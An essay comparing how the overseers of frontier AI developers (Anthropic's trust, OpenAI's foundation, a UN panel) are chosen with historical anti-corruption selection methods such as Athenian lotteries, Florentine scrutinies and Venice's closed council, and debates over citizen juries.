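# What historical anti-corruption selection procedures suggest for choosing the stewards of frontier AI

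## How the people who oversee frontier AI are chosen today

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. A few companies build these systems, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Most people with power over these companies hold it as founders, managers or investors. Stewards are the small number of people who have formal power over a developer or its systems and are supposed to use it for the public. They may be trustees, directors or public commissioners.

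The people who oversee frontier AI could face large decisions. When Anthropic announced the trust that now elects most of its board, it gave the example of a company that has to choose between checking future models carefully for catastrophic risks and getting to market first. It argued that laws and social norms had yet to catch up with the technology. That leaves a good deal to the judgement of whoever holds the seat. Unlike a rule, which anyone can read before it applies, that judgement depends on who is chosen, so the selection procedure influences many decisions that a rule would otherwise settle.

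Republics, empires and churches have been trying to keep corruption out of the selection of officials for about 2,500 years. Several of them came to assume that rich men and organised groups would pursue any office worth having, so they used lotteries, sealed votes, anonymous examinations and locked doors. The bodies that oversee frontier AI use hardly any of these safeguards. At the two companies described below, the current members of those bodies choose the new ones.

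### What a board does, and for whom

In an ordinary American company, the stockholders elect a board of directors. The board appoints and supervises the chief executive, who hires everyone else. Stockholders can also remove directors and sue them, and companies often pay directors partly in shares. As Anthropic pointed out in the same announcement, these arrangements all encourage directors to serve the stockholders' financial interests. People who own no stock, including those the company's products might harm, have no such influence over directors.

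Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a Delaware legal form that lets directors weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The legal form protects directors who want to give up some profit for safety, but it does little about those who don't, because only stockholders can replace them. Anthropic therefore created another stockholder, which has no financial stake and a duty to the public purpose, and gave it the power to elect most of the board.

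### Anthropic's trust

That stockholder is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees. It holds a special class of stock, Class T, which has no economic value but lets the trust elect directors. Under the original plan, described in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust would elect one of five directors, then two, then three. The board now has seven seats. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before the company sold shares to the public, the trust has the general authority to elect and remove a majority of the directors.

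According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the filing gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. They advise the company's leaders, and the trust receives notice of certain major actions, but its main power is choosing directors. Any flaw in how the trustees are chosen therefore affects who sits on the board.

Anthropic's own board chose the original five trustees after a year-long search with interviews. Anthropic said it had looked for thoughtfulness, strong character and a deep understanding of AI's risks, benefits and likely course. The five were Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute; Kanika Bahl, head of the development charity Evidence Action; Neil Buddy Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies how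 to make AI systems act as their makers intend; and Zach Robinson, interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US. Trustees serve for one year, and, at least formally, the trustees rather than the board now vote on who comes next.

This arrangement, in which a body's sitting members choose its new members, is called co-optation. There is a decent case for it. Stockholders would pick trustees with the share price in mind, a government might pick them for loyalty, and a public election would require campaigns and campaign money. The sitting trustees at least know the work and have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic also presented the trust as an experiment it was not yet ready to recommend to others.

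Shah, the chair, is the only one of the original five trustees still serving. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) listed three others in office at the time of the October filing: Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who joined in the summer of 2026; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, who joined in October. The fifth seat had been empty since August, when the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust for an executive job at Anthropic, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026).

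Unlike Christiano, none of the four made a career in AI safety research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judged that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Whether that is a fault depends on what one wants from trustees who mainly pick directors. Either way, the trust's membership changed one vacancy at a time, through votes that the public did not see, and nobody outside the trust had any say in it.

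Anthropic's say in choosing trustees is harder to establish. When Cuéllar joined, the company wrote that existing trustees select new ones in consultation with it. That could mean anything from a courtesy call to the company drawing up the list. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post from early October, pointed out that the trust agreement was not public and might contain further rules on choosing trustees. A separate voting agreement, also private, might bind the trust in its choice of directors. Two weeks later, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust as working under undisclosed terms. Kahn's report on Stubbs opens by saying that Anthropic had named him to the trust. This may be journalistic shorthand, but readers cannot tell from the phrase "in consultation"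 alone.

According to loops, Anthropic's board before its stock market listing had two directors elected by common stockholders (the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, chief executive and president), one elected by investors (Yasmin Razavi) and four seats for the trust. Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan held three of the trust's seats, and the fourth had been vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The listing changed who controls the three seats that don't belong to the trust. Anthropic's seven co-founders now jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the general stockholder vote. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by TechCrunch, that is enough to elect three directors.

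With one trust seat empty, the board has three directors from the trust and three from elsewhere, so the trust lacks the majority it is entitled to appoint. Its main power is to fill seats, and it loses more of that power each month it leaves one empty. According to loops, the charter in force before the listing has the chief executive break ties, provided that he sits on the board and has no conflict of interest.

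The company also has a formal part in one of the trust's four choices. When the trust names someone to the "designated" seat, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and put the matter to a vote of employees, 凤凰网 reported. Stock exchange rules would normally require independent directors on such a committee. Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power makes it a "controlled company", and it has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report.

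### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI has a similar arrangement but a different history. It began as a nonprofit and later created a business under it. Under the structure adopted in October 2025, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the directors of OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation like Anthropic. The foundation has no members or stockholders to elect its own board. Its existing directors choose new ones, which is also co-optation.

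Anthropic's trustees do not sit on the board they elect, whereas nearly all of the OpenAI foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when its new structure took effect. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chaired the safety and security committee. Sam Altman, the chief executive, sat on both boards. As foundation directors, the members of this small group chose their own successors and had the power to fill the company board seats they held themselves. This overlap has a real advantage, since it keeps the foundation well informed, while separate overseers might know only what the managers chose to tell them. But few people conclude that they themselves have done badly, and an appointing body is useful mainly when it can reach that conclusion about the people it appointed.

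### The United Nations panel

Unlike in the other two cases, the people who vote on the members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI don't serve on it themselves. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 to assess research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Its forty members advise governments and have no power over any company, so they are stewards only in a loose sense.

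The Secretary-General issues an open call for candidates and draws up a list of forty, considering expertise and regional and gender balance. The General Assembly then appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff may not serve. Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. More than 2,600 people applied, and in February 2026 the Assembly approved the Secretary-General's forty candidates by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

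This procedure involves far more parties in the formal decision than any trust could, but it is less clear that it gives them more of the actual choice. The states received forty names for forty seats, so they could accept or refuse but could not choose one candidate over another. The Secretary-General and his staff had already done nearly all the selecting when they narrowed the field from 2,600 to forty. The cap on members who share a nationality or employer is probably a more useful safeguard than the vote, since it limits what any single government or company could gain even if whoever drew up the list favoured it.

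### Four ways to corrupt a selection

These procedures have to guard against capture and faction. Capture is a private interest gaining lasting control over a body meant to serve the public. A faction is a group that acts together to win offices for its own members. The two often occur together, but an industry can capture a regulator whose members have never plotted anything, and a faction can seek office because of its beliefs, with no money behind it. A frontier AI developer faces both dangers, because a great deal of money is at stake (KSL put Anthropic's expected valuation at $1.5 trillion) and people in and around the field hold strong and organised views on how the technology should develop.

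Someone who wants to corrupt the selection of a steward can target the list of candidates, the voters, the winner, or the rule of succession.

Packing the pool means controlling the list of people from which office-holders are chosen. It is the hardest method to notice, because everyone who acts later can be honest. Suppose choosers pick five trustees from a large pool without knowing the candidates' loyalties, so that each pick is in effect random. If 30% of the pool leans towards the company, the chance that at least three of the five do is about 16%. If the share is 60%, the chance is about 68%. Nobody has bribed anyone or broken a rule, and an observer who watched only the final choice would see nothing wrong. It therefore matters what "in consultation with" means at Anthropic and who narrowed the pool at the UN.

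The most obvious way to corrupt the choice is to bribe the electors, the people who vote on who gets the office. How hard this is depends on how many electors a briber needs and whether the briber can find them in time. If a simple majority is enough, a briber needs only three members of a full trust of five, and all five names are public year-round. The bribe need not be cash. A briber could donate to a charity or research institute that an elector runs, or arrange a board seat elsewhere for an elector near the end of a career. Any small, standing, publicly known electorate has this weakness, so this is not a criticism of the current trustees.

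A steward can also be chosen honestly and give in to pressure later. That pressure works through whatever the steward still wants or fears, such as another term, a later job or a quiet life. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts how strong it was for OpenAI's directors, who fired Altman in November 2023 and saw him return four days later after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors. Anthropic's one-year terms let the trust drop a bad trustee quickly, but they also mean that an awkward trustee has to ask colleagues for another term every year.

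The last method is to let insiders choose their successors, and this is the trust's weak point. With five seats, one-year terms and a simple majority, any three trustees who vote together can fill every seat as it comes up, including their own, and control the whole trust within a year. Vacancies make this easier. Just before Stubbs joined, two seats were empty and only Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke were in office. If a majority of the sitting trustees was enough, two people could choose a new trustee, who would then help choose most of the board of one of the world's leading AI companies. Even without a conspiracy, a body that renews itself this way can drift far from its purpose while each appointment looks sensible, because people tend to trust candidates they already know or who are recommended by someone they trust. Anthropic's board picked the original trustees, and they and their successors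 picked the rest, so every trustee's place traces back, through a few votes, to the company whose board the trust is supposed to hold accountable.

A defence against one of these methods can be useless against another. A lottery defeats a buyer who has to know in advance whom to pay, but not one who has packed the pool it draws from. Locking the electors in a room protects the vote but doesn't protect the winner from influence afterwards. Older institutions are worth studying because most of them ran for centuries against rich, patient and well-informed opponents. Each of the five below focused mainly on a different part of the problem.

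| Institution | Dates | Office filled | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athens | 5th and 4th centuries BC | Councillors, jurors and most magistrates | Selection by lot (a random draw) among citizens who put themselves forward |
| Imperial China | About 600 to 1905 | Officials of the imperial civil service | Competitive written examinations, in later centuries with the candidates' names hidden from the examiners |
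| Florence | From 1328, under Medici management after 1434 | The Signoria, the city's chief executive council | A secret vote on who was fit to serve, then a draw from bags holding the names that passed |
| Venice | 1268 to 1797 | The doge, head of state for life | Alternating lots and votes to produce 41 electors, at least 25 of whom had to agree |
| Papal conclave | 1274 to the present, with early interruptions | The pope | Secret ballots by cardinals in seclusion, until one candidate has two thirds |

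## Deciding what the body does and whether citizens or specialists should sit on it

Anyone designing a selection procedure has to settle what the body will do before deciding who should sit on it. An engineer who can find a flaw in a developer's safety argument has no special claim to decide what values a model should have, and someone who has never written code may be well able to judge whether an official did a company a favour.

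People who want the public to have a say over AI often propose a citizens' assembly, in which ordinary people drawn by lot hear from experts, discuss a question and make recommendations. Whether that is the right body depends on the job. The political theorist Samuel Bagg has worked out in some detail when people chosen this way resist corruption and when they don't.

### Bagg's case for lots as a guard against corruption

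Modern supporters of selection by lot, or sortition, usually favor it because a randomly drawn legislature would look and think more like the public than an elected one does. Bagg (2022), in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, thinks this focus on representation mostly misreads the history. Athens introduced lots largely to stop anyone from steadily promoting himself and his followers. The Italian republics used them to keep factions from rigging elections, and England introduced them into jury trials to keep powerful people from interfering. Many historical lotteries drew from a small pool, so the winners did not resemble the population, but they could still block a takeover because no faction had picked them.

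Bagg takes the underlying logic from the theorist Peter Stone, who argues that any procedure that lets good reasons affect a choice also lets in bad ones. A president appointing a regulator can weigh competence but also a donor's wishes, while a lottery excludes both. A lottery is therefore worth using only where keeping out the bad reasons matters more than losing the good ones, which rules it out for choosing surgeons.

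Bagg sees two further benefits in choosing ordinary people. They have no public career to advance, so a company cannot influence them with the prospect of a job in the industry, as it can with regulators. It has to use cash or threats, which are easier to police. Ordinary people also haven't spent years absorbing the same assumptions as their colleagues, which can bias officials towards an industry even when nobody pays them.

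Both benefits fade if novices need a long education before they can act, and Bagg thinks new lawmakers do. Lawmaking has no fixed subject, and money spent on hospitals is not available for schools, so a legislator who wants an independent opinion on one bill needs some grasp of many others. That takes years, and members who serve that long will form factions and acquire careers, like other politicians. If they serve only briefly, they will depend on whoever briefs them, and anyone who wants to control the result will try to control the briefing. Giving each body a single issue doesn't solve this, because somebody still has to weigh hospitals against schools, and the organisers would end up doing it out of public view.

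It is much easier to prepare for a narrow judgement against a stated standard than for an open question such as what would best serve the public. Whether an official favoured a company in breach of a rule written beforehand has a yes-or-no answer, and Bagg thinks citizens could prepare to judge this in days. Sutherland had also argued, in *What Sortition Can and Cannot Do*, that people drawn by lot should only judge.

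### Citizen oversight juries

Bagg's main proposal is the citizen oversight jury, which would examine a government decision roughly as a trial jury examines a criminal charge. The organisers draw jurors from the whole population and require them to serve, because volunteers tend to differ from everyone else. Jurors serve for the entire process, which lasts a few weeks at most. They answer a single question, such as whether a regulator favoured a private company at the public's expense. One advocate tries to prove that it did, and another defends the decision.

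The advocates also do most of the teaching. In an ordinary citizens' assembly, supposedly neutral staff choose the speakers and prepare the background papers, and members are unlikely to notice if the staff favor one side. Members can more easily discount the claims of open partisans, and each partisan has a motive to point out what the other left out.

A jury's other rules also depend on the kind of decision. It might meet only when an outside group appeals, or automatically for every defence contract above a certain value. It might be able to cancel a decision, or only to send it to judges, experts or legislators for review. The burden of proof can also vary. Challengers of a defence contract might have to show beyond reasonable doubt that the winning firm manipulated officials, while challengers of a large merger might only have to show some harm to the public interest.

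The merger standard comes close to the open-ended judgement that Bagg warns against. He replies that people can often tell that an outcome violates the public interest without knowing which outcome would serve it best. That seems right for an auctioneer who took bribes but less convincing for a merger, where honest economists may disagree about the effects for years.

Bagg worries most that a jury adds another body able to block change and so protects the status quo. Some people would count that as an advantage when the change is the release of a risky AI system. The evidence for the scheme is indirect, since he argues largely by analogy with trial juries and asks governments to experiment.

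### Whether a lottery could fill a legislature

The philosopher Alexander Guerrero wants to go further and replace elections altogether. His book *Lottocracy* (2024) describes twenty national legislatures, each covering a single subject, such as water quality, and made up of 450 members drawn by lot. Members serve three years, and a third of them leave each year. Guerrero expects them to arrive knowing little, so each legislature has a learning phase in which members hear from experts, advocates and people a policy would affect. To prevent anyone from picking experts who favour one side, the organisers might draw them at random from a database while an assembly of veteran members supervises.

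This is a serious reply to the worry about briefings, but whoever decides which experts enter the database can still favour one side. According to a review of the book in Boston Review, the experts may be captured, probably only special interests would have the time and money to prepare proposals for a water-quality legislature, and an industry facing regulation could flood it with distractions. The review also raises the question of why the experts shouldn't decide, if the organisers can identify the true ones. Bagg can answer this more easily than Guerrero can, because an oversight jury needs citizens for their independence rather than their knowledge of water.

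In *Lottocracy*, another review of the book, Greene (2026) objects that Guerrero's assemblies leave little room for organised opposition, which can keep a group from agreeing too easily. Having opposing advocates argue before a jury would restore some of that opposition.

Political scientist Hélène Landemore, who also favours giving randomly chosen citizens real power, argues that a group of people who think differently can reach better decisions. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) cites nearly 600 deliberations by randomly chosen citizens over twenty years, including Irish assemblies that led to successful referendums on same-sex marriage and abortion.

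The Irish cases are good evidence that ordinary people can handle hard moral questions. They are weaker evidence about whether citizens' assemblies can resist money, because the assemblies made recommendations and the voters decided. Landa and Pevnick (2020), in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?*, observe that organised interests have little reason to target a body without authority. They add that variety of thought improves decisions only if the members are trying to serve the public.

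Direct observation gives Bagg some support. *The Oasis and the Mirage* reports Pénigaud de Mourgues's observations of two French citizens' conventions, one on climate and one on the end of life. Members were very compliant towards the organisers and "alarmingly unaware" of how much the organisers influenced their work. The facilitators who ran the discussions were the real "masterminds" and faced few checks. The information members received also shaped their judgements more than their discussions with one another did. These were only two conventions, and Pénigaud de Mourgues warns against extrapolating from them to assemblies with binding power, whose members would face pressures that the members of these conventions did not.

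Most of these objections do not rule out a more modest role for assemblies. *Random Selection, Democracy and Citizen Expertise* (2024) argues that Guerrero fails to show that lotteries would bring out more of citizens' expertise than elections do, but that assemblies can still be valuable alongside elected and appointed bodies.

### Critics who would let such bodies only advise

Landa and Pevnick would let citizens drawn by lot inform public debate but not make binding decisions. Unlike elected politicians, people drawn by lot don't risk losing the next election if they sell out. A trade group known for rewarding the body's former members could therefore influence current ones without making an explicit offer. Shorter terms give such relationships less time to form but leave members more dependent on permanent staff. Reducing the body's powers weakens the incentive to corrupt it but also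 makes it less useful.

This contradicts Bagg, who thinks ordinary people are free of career incentives. Landa and Pevnick think that being chosen by lottery creates one. Which of them is right probably depends on how long people serve and whether a company can find out how they voted. A member who sits for two years has a known name, a voting record and plenty of time to meet people. A company has much less reason to bribe a juror who serves for two weeks and votes in secret, because it can't check how the juror voted. Bagg would add the protections that some trial jurors already have, including anonymity, media blackouts and monitoring afterwards. AI developers could put unusual strain on these protections, because a company worth more than a trillion dollars could make every juror rich at little cost to itself.

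Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, objects to randomly selected citizen bodies on grounds of legitimacy. Supporters say that a random group mirrors the public, and that study and discussion filter out its ignorance and prejudice. Lafont argues that members who have studied a question often no longer think what the public thinks, so they can't claim to speak for it, and a citizen who disagrees with their majority has no reason to defer to them. If the group's merit is its better judgement, there is no obvious reason to insist that it mirror the public. Courts, for example, already exclude people from juries to make them more impartial.

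Lafont would have such groups inform the public instead of deciding for it. A minority could, for example, cite a group's conclusion as evidence that more people would share the minority's view if they knew more.

Lafont's objection is strongest against a body that claims to speak for everyone. An oversight jury doesn't need to make that claim, since it applies a standard that someone with authority has already set. Lafont is defending the right of citizens to rule themselves, but voters have no say in choosing Anthropic's trustees or the directors of OpenAI's foundation, so a jury able to challenge those people would take no power from voters.

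### Proposals to give citizens a say over AI

"Democratising AI" can mean making AI tools widely available or sharing out the profits (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, *Democratising AI*, 2023). The proposals below concern control over decisions.

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) sketches a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 randomly selected Americans, who would serve for two years. A constitution is a document setting out the values and rules that a developer trains its model to follow. After a three-month briefing, the council would choose three constitutions from drafts by developers, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. Only developers that wanted federal contracts would have to use one of the three. Frazier offers this to start a conversation and expects the details to need work.

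Choosing between finished texts is a narrower job than writing one, which counts in the council's favour. But the members would have no stated standard to choose by, and experts from government and industry would compile their training materials. Developers would also submit some of the drafts and then sell models under the winning ones. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would have a lot of influence, because it would vet the training materials, analyse the drafts and recall the council if a constitution became outdated. Frazier gives it no vote on the constitutions, but a company wanting to influence the outcome would probably start with the Center.

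One Project's *How to Make AI Serve the Public* proposes a Global AI Assembly, or GAIA, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Citizens' assemblies would set AI's goals and decide which risks are unacceptable and how to share the wealth AI creates. A body of experts would turn these decisions into binding standards, which governments could enforce through their control of advanced chips, among other means. One Project does not say how many people would sit in the assemblies.

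Separating goals from technical standards is sensible, but the citizens' half of this plan is a very open-ended political task. One Project argues that assemblies drawn by lot resist lobbying because they have no donors to please. That argument addresses how members are chosen, but not who briefs them.

Landemore and Tasioulas, in *We need to democratize AI*, responded to the OpenAI board's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman. They blamed the board's collapse partly on a lack of legitimacy, since four people had made the decision and owed nobody an explanation. They proposed that citizens' assemblies hold AI companies to account, which is closer to oversight than the plans for GAIA or Frazier's council. An assembly might not have held out any better, since the company would still have needed its employees and investors. Earlier in 2023, Landemore and colleagues had proposed that the United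 Nations commission a global assembly to agree on the limits of AI, with local assemblies to write more specific policies.

*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, August 2026) takes a more selective approach. Xiyue would have assemblies state a society's values and the risks it will accept, and later review whether institutions acted legitimately. Assemblies would not diagnose technical incidents, which need fast work by specialists and may involve information that is dangerous to spread. In an emergency, officials would act within limits that an assembly had helped set in advance. Xiyue and Bagg agree about review but disagree about values, which citizens would have to settle without the kind of written standard that keeps Bagg's juries independent.

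Public exercises on AI have so far had much less power than these proposals would give them. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, forty randomly selected people from French-speaking Switzerland produced twenty proposals on responsible AI in November 2025, after recruitment that started with 7,000 random addresses from the Federal Statistical Office. In Britain, the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends that the government set up a standing assembly.

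OpenAI paid ten teams to test ways of collecting public views on how AI should behave, and Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to gather rules for a chatbot from a sample of Americans. The Odyssean Institute, which promotes citizen deliberation, pointed out that OpenAI kept all the decisions for itself and that the public's rules affected only part of the training of Anthropic's chatbot. Some of those rules, such as "AI should be more convenient", were of little use, which the institute blamed on the organisers for giving participants too little background. A citizens' body therefore has to teach its members enough to say something useful, without relying entirely on teachers who have an interest in the answer.

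### Matching AI decisions to the people who make them

Stewards of frontier AI might have to make several quite different kinds of decision. The table gives rough ratings of how much expertise and speed each one needs.

| Task | Expertise | Time available | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging a safety case | Very high | Days to weeks | Specialists |
| Approving a release | High on the facts, low on how much risk to accept | Weeks | Split: citizens help set the limit, specialists apply it |
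| Hiring a chief executive | High, mostly about people and the company | Months | Specialists |
| Firing a chief executive | High, mostly about people and the company | Sometimes hours | Specialists |
| Setting a model's values | Moderate | Months | Split: specialists draft, citizens choose |
| Checking stewards for favouritism | Low, if a written standard exists | Weeks | Citizens |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A serious flaw in it may be a test that nobody ran, and if two experts disagree about that flaw, jurors might end up judging which one sounded more confident. A full safety case may also contain details that would help an attacker, which is a reason to show it to few people.

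Approving a release involves a technical question and a moral one. Specialists can better judge how likely a system is to cause serious harm, but they have no special authority on how much risk the public should bear for the benefits. Citizens could help set a limit on that risk before any particular system is ready, when less money depends on the answer. Specialists would then decide whether a system falls within the limit. But limits written in advance will fit new systems badly, and specialists will gain power from interpreting them.

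Decisions about chief executives should mostly go to a small standing body, because they may have to be made quickly. After OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, nobody could have summoned and briefed a jury before he returned. Citizens could later judge whether a director had hidden a conflict of interest, but they would be poorly placed to judge how well the chief executive had done the job. They would also be poorly placed to choose directors, the main job of Anthropic's trust, which is usually less urgent but requires knowledge of the candidates and the company.

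The case for citizens is strong for decisions about a model's values, because expertise can't settle them and there is usually time to deliberate. But Bagg's safeguards are weakest for these decisions. Short terms, a choice between finished drafts, and briefings from openly opposed sides would restore some of the protection that a written standard gives a jury.

Checking for favouritism is the task that suits citizens best, but a jury needs a standard to apply, and AI law may not supply one. The jury could instead use the developer's own published safety policy and decide whether the company and its stewards had kept their promises. But a company that expects a jury to enforce its promises may make them vaguer, so someone independent should have to approve the wording.

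The standing seats on a body like Anthropic's trust therefore belong mainly to specialists, with citizens called in to help set limits and review conduct. The specialists could still be chosen by lottery from a list of qualified people. A fair draw would stop a developer from picking its favourites, but the winners would still have careers to protect and assumptions in common. Many people who understand frontier AI have worked for one of the developers or might like to, so the rules on who may enter the list have to deal with conflicts of interest.

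## Deciding who may be chosen

A vote or a lottery can only select someone on the list of candidates. The Medici banking family dominated Florence from 1434 to 1494 largely by controlling who was on that list. They seldom held high office, and the city's constitution looked largely unchanged. Venice closed its list openly, by law, and the families already on it supplied nearly every later head of state.

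### How Florence filled its bags

In 1328 Florence began choosing its highest officials by a vote followed by a lottery. The most important sat in the Signoria, the chief executive council, which from 1343 consisted of eight priors and a Standard-bearer of Justice. The city replaced the Signoria's members every two months and those of two advisory councils almost as often, so it had to fill about 150 seats a year.

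The vote, called the scrutiny, usually took place every five years. According to *Wealth Accumulation and Institutional Capture* (Belloc, Drago and colleagues, 2022), neighbourhoods and guilds submitted lists of citizens, and a commission voted on each name. The commission consisted of the men holding the top offices and 80 prominent citizens they picked, so the government of the day had a large say in who could succeed it. Names that passed were put on tickets and into separate bags for each office, district and group of guilds. The separate bags guaranteed each quarter of the city two of the eight priors, and also ensured that two of the eight came from the lesser guilds.

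The bags lay in a locked chest in the church of Santa Croce, according to Brown University's *Brief Historical Overview* of the Florentine offices. For each draw, officials took the chest to the palace and opened it in front of the sitting government. A notary then pulled out names, starting with the oldest bags. Florentines called a man "seen" when his name came out and "seated" when he took office.

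Many men whose names were drawn never took office. The notary passed over anyone who was dead, absent, too young or behind with his taxes. A man who had just served could not return to the same office for a year or enter another of the top offices for four months, and his relatives had to wait eight months. Between 1393 and 1479 the registers record 34,546 draws for 10,375 seats, or more than three names for each seat. The true number was higher, because the registers rarely list men excluded by the rule on recent service.

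These bars were a sensible protection, since they stopped even a large clan with dozens of tickets from filling the government with relatives. The notary also checked each man's circumstances on the day of the draw, because a ticket may have been in the bag for twenty years. But whoever controlled the tax records could remove an opponent by finding a debt, and Belloc and colleagues cannot rule out that some rejections for unpaid tax were political.

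Florence had a broad political class for a city of perhaps 50,000 people at most. Kent (1975), in *The Florentine Reggimento in the Fifteenth Century*, examined the scrutiny of 1433, in which members of the greater guilds received 4,658 nominations. About 1,760 of these (38%) passed, and Kent identified 325 families among the successful men.

Nominees without a family claim to office were much less likely to pass. In the seven districts that kept separate figures, 230 of the 1,029 nominees with such a claim passed, compared with six of the 452 who had neither a family claim nor an earlier success of their own. Men also lobbied for a ticket. The merchant Gregorio Dati resolved in his diary to stop seeking help in getting his name into the bags.

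### How the Medici chose the names

After the scrutiny, a few officials called accoppiatori decided which bag each ticket went into. This became one of the most valuable jobs in Florence. In about 1387 the government introduced an extra bag, the borsellino or "little bag", for men it considered especially loyal. Half of the six priors' seats belonging to the greater guilds were then filled from it. A man in the little bag had far better odds than a man in the general one, although both had passed the same vote and either, if drawn, could truthfully say he was chosen by lot.

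The registers show a trace of this sorting, according to Brown University. The notary had to draw fewer names from the little bag for each man seated, presumably because nobody put in the names of men who would turn out to be ineligible.

The Medici's rivals also tried to manage the list, but did it badly. In 1433 the faction around Rinaldo degli Albizzi banished Cosimo de' Medici, by then the republic's largest lender, and the new regime held a scrutiny. It combined the new tickets with old ones dating from as early as 1391, so the bags still held many men it distrusted. At the end of August 1434 the notary drew a Signoria friendly to Cosimo. Rinaldo wanted to stop it from taking office, burn the bags and hold another scrutiny, but this didn't happen. Within a month the new government had called an assembly of citizens, which approved a balìa, a temporary commission with emergency powers.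 The balìa recalled Cosimo and exiled Rinaldo.

Cosimo's party was more thorough. According to Machiavelli's *History of Florence*, it held a new scrutiny and replaced its opponents' names in the bags with those of its friends. It then decided that a draw was too risky even with friendly names, having seen what chance had done to its enemies, and let the accoppiatori and the outgoing Signoria choose the most powerful magistrates. Machiavelli wrote about ninety years later, but for a Medici patron, and he had little reason to invent the story.

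*The Government of Florence under the Medici*, by the historian Nicolai Rubinstein, shows that the accoppiatori put the names of a few reliable men in the bags, and the notary drew from those. Florentines called this choosing "by hand". The chest, the notary and the ceremony remained, so a spectator would have seen an ordinary draw. The official register has no names for the Signoria chosen in October 1434, possibly because its members were picked by hand. It has the same gap for October 1433, when Cosimo's enemies were in charge, so the Medici probably did not invent the method.

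Historians including John Najemy, who wrote the standard account of Florence's fourteenth-century elections, regard the draws as random until at least the late 1420s. Belloc and colleagues tested this by checking whether a man's surname predicted how often he was drawn. From 1393 to 1426 it rarely did, and the few exceptions included both Medici supporters and opponents. From 1427 to 1456, every family of known allegiance that was drawn unusually often belonged to the Medici party. With more than 400 families in the data, about ten would cross the statistical threshold by chance, but chance would not produce such a consistent bias towards one party.

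The study divides its periods at 1427, seven years before Cosimo's return, and its record of who supported whom dates from 1426, so it can't show exactly when the manipulation began. It does give some idea of how much people gained from being in a packed pool. An extra term in office was associated with a rise of about one percentile in the city's wealth ranking before the Medici, and about four and a half percentiles by 1480. The city also started paying members of the Medici faction higher interest on their loans.

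### Venice closes its council

Venice's Great Council elected most of the city's officials, and electors drawn from its members chose the doge, the head of state. For much of the thirteenth century, a handful of nominators named a hundred members each year and could in theory name any free citizen. Newly rich families wanted to join, and older families resisted.

The law of 1297, known as the Serrata, or closing, let current members and anyone who had sat in the previous four years sit for good if they won twelve votes in the Council of Forty, a senior court. Newcomers needed approval from the doge, his councillors and the Forty. The council then raised the number of votes newcomers needed, first to a majority of the Forty, then to 25 and finally to 30. By 1323 a new member also had to have an ancestor who had held high office, which in effect made membership hereditary.

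Mowbray and Gollmann, in *Electing the Doge of Venice*, compared the families on the council with the list of doges. The 75 doges elected under the rules of 1268 had only 44 surnames, and 70 of the 75 came from families that had a seat in 1297. More than a third came from thirteen of the city's traditional founding families. The elaborate mixture of lots and votes could not produce a doge from outside the council.

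The figure of 70 out of 75 slightly overstates the law's effect. The first few of these doges took office before 1297, and many families had fewer chances to produce a doge because they joined the council centuries later, some by giving money to the state in wartime. But nearly 23% of the families seated in 1297 had died out by 1400, which makes the dominance of the rest more striking.

Venice also shows that rival factions can share a closed pool. The closing more than doubled the council, to over 1,100 members by 1300, and gave many rival families a permanent share of power. Many historians credit it with sparing Venice the feuds that destroyed other Italian republics. An AI oversight body could develop the same way, with its seats shared fairly among people from several competing developers but no one representing people outside the industry.

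### Signs of a packed pool

Watching for a shrinking list of eligible people would have missed both of these cases. Venice's council grew when it closed. In Florence, the number of families holding top office rose from 387 in 1393–1426 to 437 in 1427–1456. Newcomers took about a fifth of the seats in the second period, and they were on average richer than the families already there. Rubinstein thought the Medici admitted such men to win their support.

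A regime can also pad the total number of names. Under the Medici, the notary turned away more men for being under age, partly because the regime put boys' names in the bags to flatter their families with the prospect of office. Florence had well over a thousand eligible men, but one small bag of names mattered more than the rest. The number to watch is therefore how many people could actually win a particular seat.

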